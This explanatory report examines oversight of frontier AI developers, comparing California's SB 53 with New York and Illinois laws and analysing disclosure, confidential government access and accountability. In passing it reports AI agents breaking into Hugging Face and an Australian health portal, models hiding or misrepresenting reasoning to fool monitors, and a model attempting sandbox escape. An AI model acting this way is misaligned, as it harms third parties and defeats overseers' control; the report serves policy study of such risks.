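# Oversight of frontier AI companies: public disclosure, government monitoring and accountability after harm

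## Frontier AI companies, their regulators and what each can see

Overseeing frontier AI companies means finding out what the builders of the most capable AI systems are doing and making them answer for any harm those systems cause. Both tasks are difficult because the companies know much more about their systems than anyone outside does. Most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the companies themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a November 2026 Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. Both were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and California has since sued.

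A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are roughly five to eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

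Compute is a rough stand-in for capability. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, adds that the large laboratories generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which models the California law covers. Anthropic (2026) has proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, combining it with a test of revenue or research spending, and perhaps adding a capability threshold later.

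### From training to release

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of it. In reinforcement learning, the developer then rewards good answers and completed tasks, and the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers can forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. A company can therefore estimate early how strong its next model will be, but laboratories rarely share these estimates. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures only after his counterpart at OpenAI had done the same. Anthropic's figures included results for three internal models dated August, September and November 2026, none of which it had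 released, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out.

Outsiders cannot check even when a company starts training a model. Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had also described a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

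Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test for biological weapons risk in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. The developer then compares such results with thresholds in its safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and decides whether development or release should go ahead. Outsiders usually get a summary. The developer keeps private the detailed results and the weak points that staff found when they attacked the model's safeguards.

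Companies often start using a model internally well before its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. A model used internally can differ a good deal from the one customers eventually receive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. An employee with the right access can also rewrite the model's instructions, deliberately or by mistake.

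In September 2026 Anthropic reported on more than 30,000 research and engineering agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) running at the same time on its internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that live monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' more than a billion decisions, and that a second, slower monitor flagged one or two records per thousand for later analysis. The first rate implies more than 21,000 blocked decisions. Readers can learn from the published figures how often the monitors intervened, but they would need the logs to find out what the agents were attempting and whether any of it was dangerous.

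Outsiders may not know that a model exists at this point. They learned of Mythos in March 2026 because Anthropic had misconfigured its publishing system, leaving nearly 3,000 internal documents, including a draft announcement, open to anyone (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). Anthropic then confirmed that it was already testing the model with selected customers.

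Once a model is released, outsiders can examine it without the company's help. Users report failures, researchers run their own tests, and journalists and competitors look for faults. The developer still holds the logs of what users asked, the alerts from its monitoring systems and its own analysis of misuse. Some models may never be released. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarizes reporting by Axios. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a model kept in-house does not trigger one.

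### Disclosure, awareness and accountability

Companies have reasons to withhold information, including some related to safety. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use could expose proprietary methods, push rivals to speed up, or help an attacker or a misbehaving model get around safeguards. They propose giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive details confidentially with regulators and auditors.

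A recent case shows the value and limits of such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and read a public and a private version of the company's risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's development of AI, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the withheld material was commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

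Three terms help to keep apart what an outsider might gain:

- *Public disclosure* is information that a developer must publish for anyone to read.
- *Government awareness* is information that officials obtain, often in confidence, through reports, testing or inspection.
- *Accountability after harm* means establishing who was responsible for an incident and imposing consequences, such as an order, a penalty or compensation.

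Public disclosure, government monitoring and accountability can each exist without the others. Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares is an example of disclosure alone. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to the filing, the value of the company's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Officials learned no more from the filing than investors did, and it did not determine who was responsible for any harm. California has monitoring without disclosure. Its Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so officials learn of risks while the public does not. Accountability would exist alone if a company paid an injured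 customer under a confidential settlement and neither the public nor any regulator learned what went wrong.

Accountability after harm needs five steps, in this order:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to a particular developer.
3. A regulator or an injured party shows that the developer breached a legal duty.
4. A sanction follows.
5. The developer, or others in its position, changes its conduct.

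A failure at any step stops the process. The first two steps depend heavily on information. The victim of a cyberattack may see only that an intruder was in the network, while the company that ran the model holds the records that identify it as the intruder. The third step depends on what the law demands. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by the lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. An injured person therefore has to rely on older, more general law. The size of the sanction affects the last step. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

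Companies in other dangerous industries have less control over the first steps of oversight. Kwon and Casper note that government inspectors work on site at US nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. For AI models in internal use, they find a circular problem: officials need information to oversee a company, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it. The comparison has limits, since a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while a company may modify an internal model continuously. If anything, that difference makes an occasional written summary a weaker substitute for an inspector.

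### From promises to statutes

The first rules for frontier AI companies were promises, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Sixteen companies signed a further set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

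President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on training runs above 10^26 operations and on the results of their safety tests. The order did not require them to disclose this information to the public. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. California later adopted the same threshold.

California's first attempt was more ambitious than its current law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down fully before they began training it. Developers would also have had to undergo yearly independent audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin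 Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, judging it too burdensome for developers, and appointed a working group to advise on a replacement.

He signed the replacement, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that were dropped: the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the independent audits. The reporting period was extended to 15 days. The law mostly requires developers to publish and report information, including a safety framework that covers internal use. The legislature reasoned that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Without the audits, the state now depends largely on what developers choose to write down.

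The attention to internal use was new. A few months earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had concluded that no governance of it existed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law in December 2025, also covers internal use and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Kwon and Casper fault both states' laws for not defining how much internal use counts as "extensive" and for not providing for independent verification. Illinois has also passed a disclosure law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. Congress has yet to pass a counterpart, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act that month.

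### The authorities

A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies. In California, the attorney general also enforces SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, receives developers' incident reports and their confidential summaries on internal use.

Three federal bodies are relevant to the oversight of frontier AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public versions of their safeguards to attack. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise,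 and a proposed programme would have it monitor AI development.

In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

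## The argument for not relying on developers' own accounts

SB 53 leaves developers to decide much of what California learns about their models. The argument that a government should not depend on their accounts has four premises:

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and have done.
2. They have commercial and legal reasons to withhold or soften that evidence.
3. Their strongest models may run inside the company for months before release, and some may never leave it.
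4. Serious harm can begin during that internal use.

According to this argument, a government that knows only what a developer chooses to tell it cannot check the developer's claims, respond to an incident in time or prove fault later.

### Who holds the evidence

In 2026 the Australian government learned of an attack on its own systems from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out. The agent, an internal one running without the safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for aggregate health figures, on June 18 (June 19 in Australia). The government's security agencies did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's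 security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on September 22. The government said the agent had reached no personal information.

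OpenAI held the records of the break-in for weeks before its staff understood what they showed, which means a developer can have the evidence without knowing it. The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

Outsiders sometimes find problems before the developer does. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that Hugging Face had repelled the July intrusion before OpenAI discovered the activity in its own systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a researcher at METR, found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Even so, a victim lacks the developer's logs, and Rein could test Anthropic's systems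 only because the company gave him access.

### Reasons to withhold or soften

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and growing while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Developers also have a legal motive not to admit failure, because an admission can become evidence in a lawsuit.

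Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his statement and a reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment-science lead, that Coxon was correct. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon worried that competition could push even a careful developer into accepting more risk. He did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners on safety.

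Developers also volunteer bad news. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was slowing the release of its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers gain from looking more responsible than their rivals. A gap in the record doesn't always mean bad faith, either. Six days after emailing Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six incident reports that did not include the Medicare case, although the company had known of it since August. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a slower track for security reasons, but readers of the six reports still had no way of knowing that a seventh case existed.

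The best-documented cases of concealment come from older industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, examines tobacco and oil. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. In 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. "Doubt is our product", one executive stated. Litigation eventually revealed the internal research. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

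The oil industry's record is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps, and researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. In public, the company treated such projections as speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

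Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Outside scientists reached the same findings as the tobacco and oil companies, because doctors could study smokers and academics could model the climate. Concealment delayed action on evidence that the public already had. The AI case is harder because outside scientists cannot do the equivalent study of a model that only its developer's staff can use.

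### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release, for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that by November many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be made safe enough to release to the public. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or produced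 a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may hold back even when doing so hurts the company, and cited the recent delay to pretraining. Neither spokesperson denied that the models were hard to control.

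The article's sources are anonymous, and it contains no test results. A reader or regulator who had only the article could not tell how often the models escaped control, or under what conditions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserve to hear from the employees directly.

Models in internal use have done harm outside their companies. One was the agent that broke into the Australian portal, and another was an unreleased OpenAI prototype that took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Such behaviour is also more common than the published cases suggest. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Free Press Journal's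 *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* adds that most of them are not known to have caused real-world harm, and that the developers run so many tests that a low failure rate produces a large total. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5 percent of runs of an adversarial test that it had no other way to complete. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

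None of the damage in these cases comes near SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Unlike the break-ins, which are on record, worse damage is still a forecast, based on how developers use models internally. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release because choices that no outsider sees today shape the products that customers get later.

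### Which premise matters most

The argument rests on developers' control of the evidence. Even if OpenAI had been perfectly candid with Australia and had written on the day its staff documented the break-in, the government would still have heard almost eight weeks late, and its officials would still have needed OpenAI's logs to confirm the account. Bad motives, which are hard to prove, make the problem worse, but the argument does not depend on them. How far the problem extends depends on internal use, because outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the company.

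The three parts of the conclusion are not equally well supported. Almost by definition, a government cannot check a claim without seeing the evidence behind it. Whether it can respond in time depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem and reports it, and Australia's 84 days are evidence against leaving both to the company. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents, which weakens the claim about proving fault. But they can obtain only the records the company has kept, and someone must first know enough to sue, which took decades in the tobacco cases.

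### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues drew a moderate lesson from their history, which they call "trust but verify". They accept that developers know their models best, but want independent means of confirming what developers say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, adopts the same principle and links it to what both reports call the evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm. According to the guide, SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can draw on.

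Relying on developers' own accounts makes the dilemma worse, because signs of danger are likely to appear first in a company's internal tests. A legislature could keep waiting for proof that the company already has. Oil companies, similarly, had detailed climate projections while climate change was still treated as unsettled in public debate.

Analysts disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides. The Carnegie paper says the law's approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. Kwon and Casper fault the law for lacking independent verification and find that officials receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying evaluation data. Their reading is more convincing, because an official with only a summary may notice that it contradicts an earlier one but cannot tell whether either matches the test results. Even the Carnegie paper calls for California to strengthen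 its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

The companies have partly accepted this argument. On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House under which each company should have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. Banking and other regulated industries likewise do not leave management as the sole judge of its own controls. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The auditors' reports would go to a committee of the company's own board.

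### What publication does, and what confidential access does

Publication opens a company's disclosures to more people than any agency could hire, including independent researchers, journalists, customers deciding what to buy, and lawyers looking for broken promises. Bommasani and colleagues would often give publication priority because citizens, reporters and academics tend to spot a technology's harms before thinly staffed agencies do. Courts and critics can also compare a company's later conduct with what it published.

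Outsiders can also use published material to compare companies. In its Summer 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for existential safety. eWeek cautions that the index covers policies, governance and disclosures, so a good grade does not certify that any particular model is safe.

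Confidential access is for evidence that a developer cannot safely publish. Charnock and colleagues would have regulators and trusted auditors get detailed answers to questions such as these about a developer's internal models:

- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?
- Do the models run without human steering for seconds, hours or days?
- Have staff tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?

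An official with access to a company's results can check the company's summary against them and warn the operator of a vulnerable system before attackers learn of the flaw. The federal government gets some of this access through testing that CAISI and the National Security Agency conduct by agreement with the companies.

Australia needed both private reporting and public disclosure. OpenAI had good reason to write to the agency privately, because announcing the flaw in the Medicare portal before it was fixed would have invited others to exploit it. But Australians learned how long OpenAI took to report it and how their government handled the warning only because the prime minister made the breach public and a minister later released the correspondence at a senator's request. Officials can also do nothing with what they learn in confidence, and then nobody outside can complain.

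### Objections

Developers have real secrets to protect. For instance, the share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, or expose a new training run to rivals well before release. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish simplified figures, or give details to regulators first and to the public after a delay. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can share more sensitive material with a government that keeps it secure. Such security is hard to achieve, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite hacks that exposed millions of US security clearances. Having inspectors read sensitive material on the company's own systems would at least avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

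Officials may also lack the skill to interpret what they see. In January 2025 the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, and it eliminated a third of the workforce at the main federal cybersecurity agency, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want compulsory audits of AI are still learning what the auditors do. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore pair more visibility for the government with investment in its capacity to understand and respond. The lack of expertise is partly a result of exclusion, since officials cannot learn to read a developer's monitoring records without seeing any, but access is of little use without staff. Outside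 evaluators can fill some of the gap in the meantime.

A third worry, which critics call "transparency washing", is that paperwork will reassure people without making anyone safer. One precedent is the first health warning required on cigarette packs, in 1966, which tobacco companies lobbied to keep to a single line. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosures should be public, so that many people can act on them, and that governments should plan in advance how to use the information. They also note that the public can mistake a test before release for an assurance of safety, and they want readers to know how much time and access the testers had and whether the developer paid them. The worry is a reasonable objection to SB 53's unverified summaries, but it is a reason for more checking, not for relying on the developer's word.

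Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The newsletter AI Central objects that large laboratories can absorb the cost of audits and new legal duties more easily than small firms or developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It adds that none of the proposals dealt with the engineering failures behind the intrusion. SB 53 partly addresses the concern about smaller firms by applying its heaviest duties only to companies above a revenue threshold. Fist and colleagues go further and would reject any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

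People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California report and worked on the Carnegie one, is now at Anthropic. An adviser on the Carnegie report has joined OpenAI, and one of its authors has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves spread expertise but also create loyalties that outsiders may reasonably distrust. But a government with no evidence of its own is easier for companies to capture, because it has to base its rules on their description of the problem.

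The hardest objection to answer is that officials who can see inside powerful models may want to use them. The US government is already a demanding customer. The Intercept reported, according to Mother Jones, that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon also cancelled its contract with Anthropic over the company's concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Critics said the deal left room for surveillance of US citizens.

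Leaving the models entirely to their developers does not remove this danger, because company insiders could misuse them without any outside check, a risk that Charnock and colleagues also raise. A law can let inspectors read test results and incident logs without letting them give the model tasks. Testers, however, have to run the model, which is a reason to give testing to a civilian agency that does not itself use the models for military or intelligence purposes, and to publish the terms of its access.

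## What developers must publish, and who checks it

SB 53 imposes different duties on frontier developers according to their size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. According to the text on AGORA, only large developers face the act's civil penalty.

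The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrower than the figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion suggest. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
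- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A framework could satisfy the law without any mention of chatbots that encourage self-harm or of minor break-ins like the one at the Australian Medicare portal.

### The safety framework and the model report

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
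- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards when a model reaches those thresholds;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- having third parties assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report;
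- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that its staff carry all this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer has to explain how it uses third parties, for example, but the law does not specify how many it must hire or what they must test. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can make material changes without anyone's approval, including replacing a rule it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

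Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can test it does not count as release.

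Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, is more than 70 pages long. It covers, among other things, whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades its monitors, and it names the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators. OpenAI could have published much less under SB 53, which requires summaries but not the data behind them.

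### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may black out parts of these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. The act gives no official the right to read that version on request. An attorney general who sued could ask a court for it, but would first need reason to suspect that the redactions hid a violation.

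No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. This ban is not limited to the required documents or to particular kinds of statement, so it should also cover interviews and blog posts. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in interpreting a test would probably not break the law.

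A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or failing to comply with its own framework. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act does not define how to count violations. If a company released a model without a safeguard that its framework required, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or one for each day the model stayed on the market.

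### Holding OpenAI to its own rules

An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch". Each developer writes its own rules, which the law then makes binding, but the state does not set how safe a model must be. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune.

This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A precise promise is easier to break, so a company that commits to specific tests and safeguards takes on more legal risk than a rival that only promises to act responsibly. The ban on false statements does little to correct this, because a vague statement is hard to prove false. Publishing the frameworks helps somewhat, because critics can compare them and embarrass a company whose promises are empty.

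In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify models before release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group argued that the rating triggered extra safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

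OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. The company accepted that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests until it developed better ones.

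Midas answered that OpenAI could not rule out the autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks alone. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But the act's good-faith exception covers statements, not a failure to comply with a framework. A court would have to interpret a framework that the defendant wrote and could have made clearer. If courts resolve such doubts in the developer's favour, developers will have an incentive to write vague frameworks.

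The allegations in September were simpler. In May OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company undertook in it to assess every new model for four kinds of risk:

- offensive cyber capability;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
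- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk, and each tier called for particular safeguards. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. Midas alleges at least three violations in 2026.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. Midas points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's models had just illustrated at Hugging Face.

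OpenAI's September defence is weaker than its February one. If the company never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, SB 53 still required it to summarize the assessments made under the framework, and their results, in each model report. OpenAI's best argument is that the system card contains the same information under other headings, and Astra's does include extensive tests of deception and monitor evasion. But readers cannot learn from those tests how serious OpenAI judged the risk to be, and the safeguards that apply under the framework depend on that judgement.

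The public does not know whether the state investigated. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. California has since sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody but the state can sue to enforce the framework, so a watchdog that finds a breach can only publicize it. Even if the state proved three violations and won the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay only $3 million.

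Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI publicly called on California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law, including its definitions and the ten subjects the framework must cover. Their acts differ from California's mainly in the powers they give officials, the size of the fines and, in Illinois, a compulsory audit.

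| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Framework and model reports | Yes | Yes; the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject | Yes; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
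| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Agency that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

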